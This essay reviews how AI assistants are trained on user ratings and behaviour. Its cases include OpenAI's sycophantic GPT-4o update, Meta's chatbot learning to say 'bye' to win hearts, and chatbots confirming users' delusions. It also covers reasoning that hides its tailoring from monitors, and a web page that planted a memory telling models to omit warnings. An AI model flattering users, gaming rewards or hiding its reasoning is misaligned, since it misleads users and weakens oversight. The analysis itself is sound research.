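GitHub announced that from April 24, 2026 it would train its models on data from people with individual Copilot plans unless they opted out. The data would include "outputs accepted or modified by you", thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, file names and the code around the cursor. GitHub had already used data from Microsoft employees and reported that this raised acceptance rates in several programming languages.

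The collection excludes Business and Enterprise customers. GitHub also says that it does not train on code stored in private repositories. But GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) explains that the prompts and suggestions the policy covers may come from work in a private repository. A programmer who read only the statement about stored code might not realise that pieces of her code could still enter the training data while she worked.

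Cursor promises in its *Data Use & Privacy Overview* not to train on customers' data when a setting called Privacy Mode is on. When the setting is off, Cursor may use their code, prompts and "editor actions" to train its models. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' policies, found the same wording in the version dated September 3, 2026.

"Editor actions" presumably includes pressing Tab, but few readers would guess from the phrase that their keystrokes are used as rewards in a two-hour cycle. Cursor has explained this openly and in detail, but in research articles that users choosing a privacy setting are unlikely to read. Users also depend on the company to keep data within the limits it has described. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* describes an internal investigation in 2026.

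These notices cover data collected for shared models, which contain no separate description of any one programmer. But GitHub has found that some programmers want suggestions immediately and constantly while others find them intrusive, and no single threshold can suit both. It is exploring a version of its assistant that would adjust how readily it offers suggestions to each person, depending on which ones they accept, dismiss or ignore. Such a tool would keep something like an inferred profile, and a programmer who had ignored a week of suggestions because she was busy might want to see and correct it.

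## Chat assistants in use that learn from ratings and behaviour

Companies that run chat assistants also train them on users' reactions. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing one such update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI was withdrawing it by April 28.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

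OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trained the update. During reinforcement learning, the model writes replies and receives several rewards for each one, such as for correctness, safety and whether users like it. The model's eventual behaviour depends on which rewards the developer includes and how heavily it weights each one.

For this update, OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, changed how the model used memory, and trained it on fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

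Adding a new reward can weaken the influence of an existing one, even if the existing one is unchanged. As a hypothetical example, suppose the main reward is 0.7 for an honest reply and 0.5 for a flattering one, while the ratings reward is 0.5 for the honest reply and 0.8 for the flattering one. If ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, at 0.66 to 0.56, but if they count for 50%, the flattering reply does, at 0.65 to 0.60.

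In an early assessment, OpenAI said that each of the changes "may have played a part" and that user ratings had "likely" amplified the shift. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests gave good results. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares the results, and the small group who tried the model seemed to like it. The comparison used both explicit feedback (thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and choices between two replies side by side) and implicit feedback (usage patterns). Both kinds helped OpenAI decide to release the model, and explicit feedback had also helped to train it.

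For the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that users preferred this version's replies, and were more likely to return to it daily. The version was known internally as HH. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user, and OpenAI confirms that some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. Its launch process had no test for sycophancy, so the company had to weigh these impressions against favourable figures, and it gave the figures more weight.

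Users complained as soon as the release was complete. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's teams concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This conclusion is more definite than OpenAI's published account, but it can't fully explain ChatGPT's flattery. In March, the company was already receiving puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. OpenAI restored a version from late March, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, included among those he called too sycophantic. Ratings may have contributed to that version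 too, since OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes them as a normal part of training. To measure the effect of the new reward, OpenAI would have to train the same model with and without it and compare the two.

### Why the approval figures looked good

An overall approval rate does not show which replies earned the approval. Flattery in a small share of conversations can raise the overall rate slightly, and a developer could easily mistake the rise for ordinary progress. The simulated therapy chatbot was similarly selective, encouraging only its vulnerable users.

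Separating requests for personal opinions from ordinary tasks would show where the rise came from, but not whether it was an improvement. To find that out, someone has to read the replies and judge them by a standard other than whether users liked them. OpenAI's testers did roughly this when they said the model felt off.

Removing the ratings reward would not have removed the incentive either. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* argues that releasing only the updates that improve retention works like a step of reinforcement learning, even if the engineers made each update for other reasons. Krueger and colleagues found a similar effect in simulations of repeated selection. Selection at OpenAI was fairly weak, because the company had made only five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year and chose HH from a handful of finalists.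 Training on ratings can adjust a model far more often, but one choice between finalists is enough to release a flattering model.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. In its first account, OpenAI also promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose between several personalities.

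In early tests on real traffic in 2025, OpenAI found that GPT-5's main model was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often with paid users. By the release of GPT-5.1 later that year, OpenAI had added emotional reliance and signs of delusion or mania to its standard safety tests. For GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI also ran long conversations with simulated users and checked every reply, because some problems appear only after many exchanges. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a rule that the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age.

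*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the most relevant change. OpenAI takes recent real conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write a replacement. Another model checks the replacements for misbehaviour. This avoids the main weakness of the April tests, because a reply can count against the new model even if the user would have liked it.

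The method's forecasts are typically off by a factor of about 1.5, but some are much worse. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) forecast that 10.6 in 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies would encourage unhealthy emotional reliance, slightly fewer than the 12.6 measured for GPT-5.2, but the rate in use was 32.1. The study's 20 kinds of misbehaviour don't include sycophancy as such. The method also replaces only one reply in each conversation, so it can't show how a user changes after a week of praise, although simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments.

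OpenAI still wants people to come back. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A company spokesperson said that return visits show ChatGPT is useful. Return visits can be a sign of usefulness, but people also came back more often when they used HH.

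### Hearts as a reward

Meta ran a more controlled test of what happens when a chatbot is rewarded for being liked. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can hold a finger on a reply to add a heart, called a Love Reaction. Users add hearts on purpose, which makes them explicit feedback, although Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) call them implicit in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. Only about one reply in 1,000 gets a heart. The researchers labelled all other replies as negative examples, although most of the users who received them had expressed no opinion.

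They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the chatbot. New users who gave hearts to a share of replies ten percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. They then trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a reply would get a heart.

Han and colleagues trained three versions of a Llama model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, but different weights on predicted hearts. They randomly assigned users to the versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

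| Weight on hearts | Hearts received, compared with no weight | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The goodbyes are a case of reward hacking. People often add a heart to close a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The model learned to say goodbye to people who had not finished talking, sometimes in every reply. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

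The 28% increase amounts to only 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies, from 100 to 128. In the same number of replies, the model added about 2,100 goodbyes, but a developer who looked only at the hearts would have seen a clear success.

The model also became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, so training on its scores could hardly have made the model more accurate. Han and colleagues used the smaller weight to limit the damage, and they suggest that a future version could reward hearts only when a reply is also very helpful.

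The versions differed only in the weight on hearts, so this experiment shows that the reward caused the changes. OpenAI changed several things at once, which makes the cause harder to isolate in its case. The experiment also shows that, outside simulations, a model can learn to please users in ways that make it less helpful. Meta did not measure whether those users were worse off.

The researchers also recommend using the reward model to screen new chatbots before release, since its scores closely tracked the actual change in hearts across ten earlier models (a correlation of 0.95). On its own it would mostly favour a positive tone, so they want other checks alongside it. OpenAI's April launch shows why those checks matter, because an accurate forecast of what users would like would have supported releasing HH.

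### Switching models as an override

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to decide whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model should answer each question. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company continuously trained the router on signals including "when users switch models", which replies people preferred, and measured correctness.

A user who switches models overrides the router's choice. If the project manager asks for a budget forecast, gets a quick answer and switches to the reasoning model, the router could learn to send similar questions there. The switch is more specific feedback than a thumbs-down, which could be about the model, the tone or the facts.

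She might also switch to the reasoning model because she wants a second opinion, or because she always uses it for work. Not switching is even weaker evidence, as with approvals in a coding agent. She may not know that she can switch, or the fast model may have given her a wrong total that looks right. For questions with a checkable answer, measuring correctness can provide some of the missing information.

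A router has less opportunity to manipulate users than a model that writes the replies, but if it relied mainly on their preferences, it could still learn to favour whichever model flatters them more. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that OpenAI later removed the router for free users and those on a $5 subscription. Their questions then went to the fast GPT-5.2 Instant by default.

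### How users rated disempowering conversations

Anthropic has compared harmful patterns in real conversations with users' ratings. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, call a conversation disempowering if it leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. A transcript rarely shows what a person's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, Claude told some users that their suspicions of a surveillance plot were "CONFIRMED". For others, it wrote romantic messages word for word and told them how many hours to wait before sending them.

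In 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 76,000 such conversations daily.

Sharma and colleagues studied ratings in a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, and this held for all three kinds of disempowerment. The share was also above average when users had visibly adopted a false belief. It was well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice, or adopted its judgements, in ways that conflicted with their own values.

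The low ratings are less informative than they look, because the researchers often identified these last cases by the user's expression of regret, and people who regret taking advice will rate it badly. Most people who adopted false beliefs expressed no regret and went on believing them. So although users can give a thumbs-down when they notice a harm, a developer who trains on ratings would reward the harms that users haven't noticed.

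The comparison doesn't show that users liked the disempowering parts, because each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. Someone who wants reassurance may also be more likely to press thumbs-up regardless of the reply. A Claude model sorted the conversations into four levels of severity. More than 95% of its labels were within one level of a human's, but a one-level difference is enough to turn a mild case into a moderate one.

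High ratings do not necessarily produce a disempowering model. Sharma and colleagues generated up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering behaviour, then picked the replies that scored highest on a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The share of disempowering replies changed little. So the reward model did not have the strong bias towards such replies that the raw ratings might suggest, but it did not correct the behaviour either.

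The records show that people outside the laboratory approve of conversations like these, as participants in experiments approved of sycophantic advice. Disempowerment potential in the rated conversations rose during 2025, but the records don't show why. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, though the people giving ratings may also have changed, or become more willing to discuss their troubles. Outsiders can seldom check, because companies usually cannot share private conversations with independent researchers, as OpenAI acknowledges.

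### When a bad answer comes to light

Programmers notice many of a coding assistant's mistakes soon enough for Cursor to include them in the reward, but the harm from bad personal advice can take months to appear. Suppose the manager asks a chatbot whether to resign, and it praises her courage and writes her resignation letter. She may press thumbs-up that evening and discover months later that she can't find another job. By then she has no reason to go back and change her rating.

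Personal advice also depends more on the user's values than software development does. In Anthropic's sample, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Software made up about 40% of all conversations, so a developer who pools all ratings could easily miss a problem confined to personal advice.

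Waiting longer before calculating the reward would help only if the developer then measured something other than use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because unhappy people turn to chatbots more, but either way, frequent use is poor evidence that someone is doing well.

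Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants could occasionally check in with users. A month later, the chatbot might ask the manager whether she is glad she sent the letter. If she answers, this would reveal advice she has come to regret. It would not help someone who still believes in a surveillance plot that the chatbot confirmed, because that person would probably thank it again.

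## Tests of whether showing people their inferred preferences protects them

Lai and colleagues expect an assistant to be safer if it shows users what it has inferred from their behaviour. Suppose the project manager's email assistant has inferred that she wants short summaries and lists this on a settings page. The page protects her only if it meets five conditions:

- The display matches what the assistant acts on.
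- She notices the entry and understands what it does to her drafts.
- She can correct it.
- Her correction changes the drafts.
- The display does not itself push her towards short summaries.

The evidence on these conditions comes from different systems, and much of it from small studies, so a design that does well on one condition could still fail another.

### Preferences that leave no trace

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so an easy way to build such a display would be to have software scan that reasoning and list the preferences it mentions. The list would miss any preference that the answer follows but the reasoning leaves out. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested 15 open-weight models with 4 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters and measured how often the reasoning mentions a preference that the answer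 follows.

Each model had to respond to a situation on which people disagree, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. It also received a cue about the user's outlook, taken from a profile, emails, Slack messages, notes or browsing history. Some cues summarised the preference directly, while others were raw material from which the model had to infer it. The researchers put the same cue either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, which is how an assistant receives emails when it searches an inbox. There were 5,000 samples with cues and 100 without.

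Depending on the type of cue, between 43% and 58% of the answers took the user's side. The researchers then checked whether the reasoning said that the model was tailoring its answer. The share of answers that follow a preference silently is

silent share = share that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records it)

For example, if half of all answers follow the preference and the reasoning mentions this in 40% of those, then 30% of all answers follow the preference with no mention of it in the reasoning.

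In all 15 models, the reasoning recorded the decision less often when the cue came from a tool rather than the user's message, and less often when the cue was raw material rather than a summary. The share of cases where the reasoning left out the decision was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for cues from tools. The email assistant's reasoning would usually be the least likely to record the decision, since the assistant infers the manager's preferences from raw emails that it retrieves with a tool.

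Asking the models to be more open did not reliably help. When they were told to name the source of every relevant piece of information and explain how it shaped the answer, the difference between tools and messages narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mostly because the models silently followed more cues in users' messages. A separate AI monitor that read the transcripts could tell a tailored answer from an untailored one about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

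The exact rates are uncertain. A second AI judge confirmed the pattern but found recorded decisions more often in every model. An answer can also agree with the user by coincidence. The researchers tried to limit this by counting only cases where the same model took no firm position without the cue.

Another approach is to limit what the system can use. *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (Radlinski, Balog and colleagues, 2022) proposes recommenders that rely solely on a plain-language profile that the user can read and control, which researchers call a scrutable profile. The survey *User Modeling and User Profiling* (2024) traces a similar aim to a 2019 recommendation method by Krisztian Balog and others. If the profile is the only information the recommender has about a user, showing the user the profile reveals all the personal information it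 can use.

Showing people their inferred preferences need not reduce a recommender's accuracy much. *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (2024) describes a recommender that works from readable profiles written by a language model. On Amazon film and television reviews and on TripAdvisor reviews, it was competitive with popular recommenders that use uninterpretable lists of numbers.

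An email assistant can't work from a profile alone, because it has to read the messages it is answering, which also contain cues. But the developer could keep the manager's old emails and click history away from the model that writes the drafts.

### An accurate entry with hidden effects

Even if the display matches the stored preference exactly, the manager may not know what the preference does. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) asked five models 100 everyday questions on subjects such as health, money and safety, and changed only what the assistant remembered about the user. In one scenario, someone with an attached garage asks where to put a petrol generator to keep it out of the rain. A good answer has to warn about carbon monoxide. Each question had two or three such critical points, and a point counted as missing only if two AI judges agreed it was left out.

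The table gives the share of answers that missed at least one critical point.

| Model | No stored preference | "Prefers short, simple answers" | Preference planted by a web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% | 84% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% | 34% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% | 5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% | 3% |

With the preference for short answers stored, 78% to 96% of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. A settings page that listed "Prefers short, simple answers" would have been accurate throughout. The manager might agree with that entry with her weekly updates in mind, without realising that it could also lead the assistant to leave a warning out of an answer about a contract.

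For the last column, the user had asked the model to summarise a news article that contained one line addressed to AI assistants. Gemini and DeepSeek saved that line every time as the user's own wish for very short answers without warnings. Gemini then answered the generator question with "Under an eave or awning." Claude Haiku never saved the line. Showing users their saved preferences could expose this kind of error only if the assistant had stored where each preference came from. Otherwise the user might assume that she had once expressed the preference herself.

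Models can also treat a passing remark as a lasting trait. In another test, the user mentioned during an unrelated chat that they got anxious and were hopeless with numbers and forms. GPT-6 Luna's note was to use gentle language and avoid making tasks feel overwhelming. Four of the five models later missed critical points more often than they did with no stored preference, by 5 to 14 percentage points. Part of the increase came simply from having had an earlier chat.

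The right answer to some questions, such as whether to buy term or whole life insurance, depended on the user's priorities. With neutral memory, DeepSeek always explained the trade-off. After the planted line, it picked an option without explaining the trade-off in 95% of answers.

Cahyono tested two remedies in a harder setting, where the assistant remembered that the user was anxious and liked short answers, and the user also asked for simplicity. One was to instruct the model to keep important information and say when it had left out details. Silent omissions fell to between 2% and 8%, but Gemini's answers still missed critical points 58% of the time, compared with 68% before. The other was to have the model list the essential points before it saw the profile, then write a short answer that included them. This reduced Gemini's rate to 44% and DeepSeek's from 47% to 19%. Users who know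 that something is missing can ask for it, but the second remedy gives more of them the critical points without their having to ask.

In a comparison across models, a stored cue raised the share of incomplete answers by 14 percentage points, mostly because it made answers shorter. Among answers of equal length, the increase was only 3 points. AI models wrote and checked the questions, and no experts reviewed them. When GPT-6 Luna simulated the user and made a plan from each answer, the plans were about equally safe with and without the planted line. Nobody has yet tested these answers on human readers, who may know less about generators.

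### Noticing that an inference is wrong

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what software could infer from their chat histories. The software extracted facts from their messages, drew inferences from those facts, and displayed each inference with a confidence score and links to the messages it was based on. These were not ChatGPT's own inferences, so the study gives no evidence of what ChatGPT acts on. Participants explored the display for about 15 minutes and then rated up to 12 inferences each. They chose half of these, and the software added others that it classified as most sensitive.

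The 18 participants rated 77% of the 215 inferences as accurate and were more curious than distressed. One said the display revealed patterns that were hard to see in the chat logs. But 14 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort was lowest for inferences that were both intrusive and surprising, and in interviews 15 participants asked how the system could have known.

One participant had pasted in a job description, and the software mistook a detail in it for a fact about the participant. It also treated another participant's single request as an ongoing habit. People can see at once how such errors arose if they follow the link to the original message, rather than having to guess from the inference alone. However, every participant had the links, so the study can't show how much they helped.

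Participants wanted to correct inferences that were wrong and to restrict the use of some that were right. A single delete button would not distinguish between these requests. Of the 166 inferences they considered accurate, they saw little use in 23. Their average comfort was 3.75 out of 5 when the AI company used an inference to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it, and 2.34 when outside software used it to take actions.

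People's agreement with an inference is also limited evidence that the inference is correct. Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2018), in *Dice in the Black Box*, had 12 people write about emotional events while an on-screen "mood meter" appeared to judge their feelings. The needle actually moved at random whenever they typed a word of more than four letters. Their median rating of the meter was "slightly accurate". One person tested it by typing "father" and "trust", saw it rise both times and concluded that it recognised positive words. Another blamed its mistakes on not having written enough.

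This was a tiny pilot, but the participants were judging a claim about their own moods, which they should have known better than anyone. If people accepted every true inference and 60% of false ones, they would call 77% of a list accurate even if only about 43% of it were true. People probably accepted a smaller share of false inferences from Monteiro and colleagues' display, since it made specific claims and linked them to messages. Still, a user's silence, or even her agreement, doesn't prove that a profile is right. Springer and colleagues also describe a tool that inferred people's personalities from their social media posts. Its users hesitated to correct the results even when they disagreed.

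All of these participants had agreed to examine a display, but in ordinary use many people may never open one. MovieLens members ignored 98.8% of the prompts to guess a film rating, and reading a page of inferred preferences takes more attention than guessing a rating.

### Corrections that change the answers

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a display that let users change an inference about themselves and immediately see a new answer. The chatbot was LLaMa2Chat-13B, an early open model. Simple classifiers called linear probes estimated the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the model's internal activity, and a panel beside the chat showed each estimate with a confidence percentage. The panel therefore did not depend on the model's descriptions of its own behaviour.

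If a user set her gender to female, for example, the software changed the model's internal activity as it wrote:

new activity = old activity + N × direction

The direction is a list of numbers, found in training, that separates conversations with female users from others, and N sets the strength of the change. The researchers tested this with 30 questions for each attribute, chosen because the answers might depend on it. They generated two answers to each question with opposite settings, such as adolescent and older adult, and asked GPT-4 to match the answers to the settings. It was right for 93% to 100% of the questions, depending on the attribute, compared with 50% for guessing, so the controls did change the answers.

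Nineteen people then used the dashboard to plan an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. After six messages, it was right about their age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Over whole conversations, it was right more often for men (70%) than for women (59%). In one case, the dashboard showed a man as a woman, and the chatbot suggested dresses. The dashboard had accurately shown how the chatbot classified him, which he needed to know to understand the suggestions.

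A display therefore has to show the preferences the system actually uses, even when the system has inferred them wrongly. If a developer made the displayed profile more flattering or plausible without changing what the model used, the profile would be less useful as a safeguard.

Changing the settings also exposed behaviour that correcting a profile could not fix. When the researchers set socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot said there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had suggested some before. When a participant did the same, his ten-day trip to the Maldives became an eight-day one. One woman got better answers when she set her gender to male, so she had to choose between an accurate profile and better answers.

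Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to how accurately it described them. This is a weak reason for trust, because a chatbot can guess someone's age correctly and still plan a poor trip. The dashboard could therefore lead people to trust the chatbot too much, although participants who discovered stereotyped answers often trusted it less.

Each participant used the system in a single session, so the study didn't test whether corrections last. Making them last may be the harder problem for an email assistant. If the manager deletes "wants short summaries" but the assistant can still read forty short summaries in her sent folder, it may infer the same preference again the next day. To prevent this, the developer has to store her correction as a rule that overrides later inferences.

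### How a display can steer people

Telling people what a system has inferred about them can change them, even if the inference is accurate. *An Audience of One* (Summers, Smith and Reczek, 2016) studied online advertisements targeted at people according to what they had searched for or bought. In one experiment, people felt more environmentally conscious after receiving an advertisement for a "green" product. Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* explains that this happened only when they knew they had received the advertisement because of their browsing history, and so took it as a statement about who they were.

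The Conversation's *Online ads know who you are but can they change you too* compares this with a classic finding that people are more likely to donate again if someone calls them charitable after their first donation. Across four studies, Summers and colleagues found that the new self-image also affected what people intended to buy. The effect occurred only when the label fitted the person's earlier behaviour at least moderately well.

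In these studies, the inference influenced people because they knew about it. Greater accuracy would not remove the risk for a profile display either, since people are more likely to accept a plausible label. A manager who reads that she is "someone who relies on AI for difficult emails" might come to rely on it more. However, a settings page is not meant to sell her anything, and none of the four studies tested one, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

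False statements about past choices can have a similar effect. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) showed 40 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected only a third of the swaps, even counting people who said afterwards that something had seemed odd.

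Later, participants saw the same pairs of faces again and chose freely. They repeated their original choice for 93% of the ordinary pairs but only 57% of the swapped ones. When they hadn't detected the swap, they repeated their original choice 44% of the time and chose the face they had first rejected the other 56%. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) had found that supermarket shoppers were no better at noticing when someone switched the jam or tea they had just chosen. Even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, shoppers noticed no more than half of the switches.

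If an assistant learns from behaviour, such an error could produce evidence that seems to confirm it. Suppose the manager has no preference about length, but her profile wrongly says that she usually chooses short summaries. If she believes it and picks the short version in 60 of her next 100 choices, the assistant will record a preference that is unlikely to be due to chance, even though she favoured short summaries only because of what the profile said.

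The face experiment probably exaggerates this danger. Participants held the wrong photograph and invented reasons for choosing it, which should commit them to that choice more than reading a line on a settings page would. The manager also has more at stake in a report to her director than the participants had in choosing between two strangers' faces.

### Defaults that people know about

An inferred profile acts much like a default. The assistant writes short summaries until the manager objects, just as an employer may enrol staff in a pension unless they opt out. Several experiments have tested whether people can resist a default once they know about it.

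Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning*, asked Carnegie Mellon alumni and New York Times readers to fill in a hypothetical directive about end-of-life care. For five treatments, such as feeding tubes, either the option that favoured comfort or the one that favoured prolonging life was already ticked. Some people learned about the default before they chose. Others learned about it afterwards and then filled in a second form with nothing ticked. The table shows how often people chose comfort, averaged over the five treatments.

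| When people chose | Comfort ticked first | Prolonging life ticked first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning about the default | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
| After a warning | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
| Again, after learning about the default | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points |

Knowing about the default seems to have weakened its effect but didn't remove it. In the last row, the earlier default still affected people's choices on a form that no longer contained it. If the manager has worked with short summaries for a month, resetting her profile to blank may not restore her original preferences.

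Fuller explanations didn't do better. Steffel, Williams and Pogacar (2016), in *Ethically Deployed Defaults*, told people what the default was meant to make them do. With a sign explaining the intention, 90% of people offered free hot chocolate at a university took whipped cream if it was the default, and 2% did if it wasn't. Without the sign, the figures were 100% and 6%. In an experiment with real payments, online workers completed an average of 9.6 surveys if they had to opt out of the extra ones and 7.0 if they had to opt in, and a warning made no reliable difference.

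Steffel and colleagues argue that people don't know how to counter a default, because the default makes them think first of reasons to keep it. Asking people to say why they would prefer one option or the other reduced the default's effect. Disclosure alone changed how fair they thought the default was, but not what they chose. A company that measured only users' opinions of its profile page could therefore wrongly conclude that the page was protecting them.

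Disclosure can do more in other settings. A card showing a chatbot's persuasive instructions weakened its influence on British people's political opinions, perhaps because they could start looking for counterarguments. The manager's next step is less obvious when she learns that her assistant leans towards short summaries. She would probably get more help from comparing a long and a short version and saying which she prefers.

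### What a personal profile leaves out

The woman who got better answers when she presented as a man had found a fault in the shared model. Even a complete and correct profile of her might not reveal that fault, because a profile lists what the system has inferred about one person, not how training has led the model to treat people like her.

Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, built an assistant in which these two kinds of learning are easy to separate. It offers reminders and suggestions without being asked, and decides when to do so. The researchers first had language models play 1,000 people going through a week of activities and reacting to an assistant's offers. They then trained a small model on about 100,000 examples from these simulations to learn general patterns of when and how people want help. The assistant adapts to its owner on her own device,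 without changing the trained model. It uses her feedback to adjust its behaviour in five areas, including timing, tone and how much it may do without asking.

A display could show the manager her settings in all five areas, but not that work took up 24% of the simulated people's activities, compared with 6.5% in an American survey of how similar people spend their time. If this made the assistant interrupt people about work too often, users would not find the cause in their settings. They might not suspect a problem either, since in a study with 34 people, satisfaction, trust and comfort all rose as the assistant adapted to them.

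The same limit applies to more serious faults. The simulated therapy chatbot described earlier gave harmful encouragement to the 2% of users who would reward it. If one of them had opened her profile, she might have read that she depended on the chatbot's advice, and agreed, but she would not have learned that the chatbot treated such users differently. Composer's needless questions also came from training on many programmers' responses, so they would not have appeared in any one programmer's profile.

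A developer can look for such faults by giving the model the same request with different profiles, as Chen and colleagues' controls allowed, and comparing the answers. A single user can try this too, but she would have to guess which profile entries matter. The developer can run thousands of comparisons and publish the results for all the model's users.

### A display for the email assistant

The 78% figure for high-effort emails in Lai and colleagues' sample dashboard could reflect what the assistant offered more than what the manager wanted. A better display would show how often she accepted each kind of draft when the assistant offered it.

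For summaries, an entry might look like this.

| Part of the entry | What the manager sees |
|---|---|
| Current behaviour | Status summaries are about 150 words long. |
| Evidence | You sent 31 of 40 short drafts and 24 of 40 long ones. We chose the length at random. You added text to 9 of the short drafts. |
| Uncertainty | You may prefer short drafts, but the difference could be due to chance. |
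| Effect | Last week's short draft left out the warning about the March figures. See the long version. |
| Controls | This is wrong. This is right, but don't use it. Use it only for some emails. |

The acceptance rates are 78% and 60%, a difference of about 18 percentage points with a margin of error of about 20 points. Saying only that she prefers short summaries would hide how weak this evidence is. The random choice of length matters because otherwise the assistant might have offered long drafts only for the hardest assignments, whose drafts she would reject more often at any length.

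The entry describes the drafts rather than her. "You sent 31 of 40 short drafts" is less of a label than "You are a concise communicator", so it should be less likely to change how she sees herself. Before she first opens the entry, the assistant could show her a long and a short draft of the same summary and ask which she prefers and why, so that she gives her own answer before seeing the inference.

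The developer would give the drafting model only the profile shown on the page and the messages it needs for the current email. Automated tests would reverse one profile entry at a time and check that the drafts change as described on the page. If the manager rejects an entry, the assistant would rewrite her latest draft to show her the result, and keep her decision until she changes it. The model would always list the essential points of an email before shortening it, regardless of the profile.

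A separate part of the page would cover the shared model. It would list the kinds of user behaviour the developer trained the model on, and what happened when the developer gave the model identical emails with different profiles. The manager couldn't edit this part, because it would describe everyone's assistant.

### A trial of the display

A developer could test whether the display protects users by randomly assigning them to four groups for eight weeks. The first group would have no display. The second could read the profile but not change it. The third would have working controls, and the fourth would have the same controls but also answer the question about the two drafts before seeing each inference.

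The assistant would have two randomly assigned biases. It would favour long summaries for half the users in each group and short ones for the other half, and users' profiles would list this as a preference. The developer would also train two versions of the shared model, one slightly more formal than the other, without mentioning formality in the profiles. If showing users their profiles works as intended, it should weaken the influence of the listed bias but do little about the unlisted one. Comparing the two would measure how much a personal profile leaves out.

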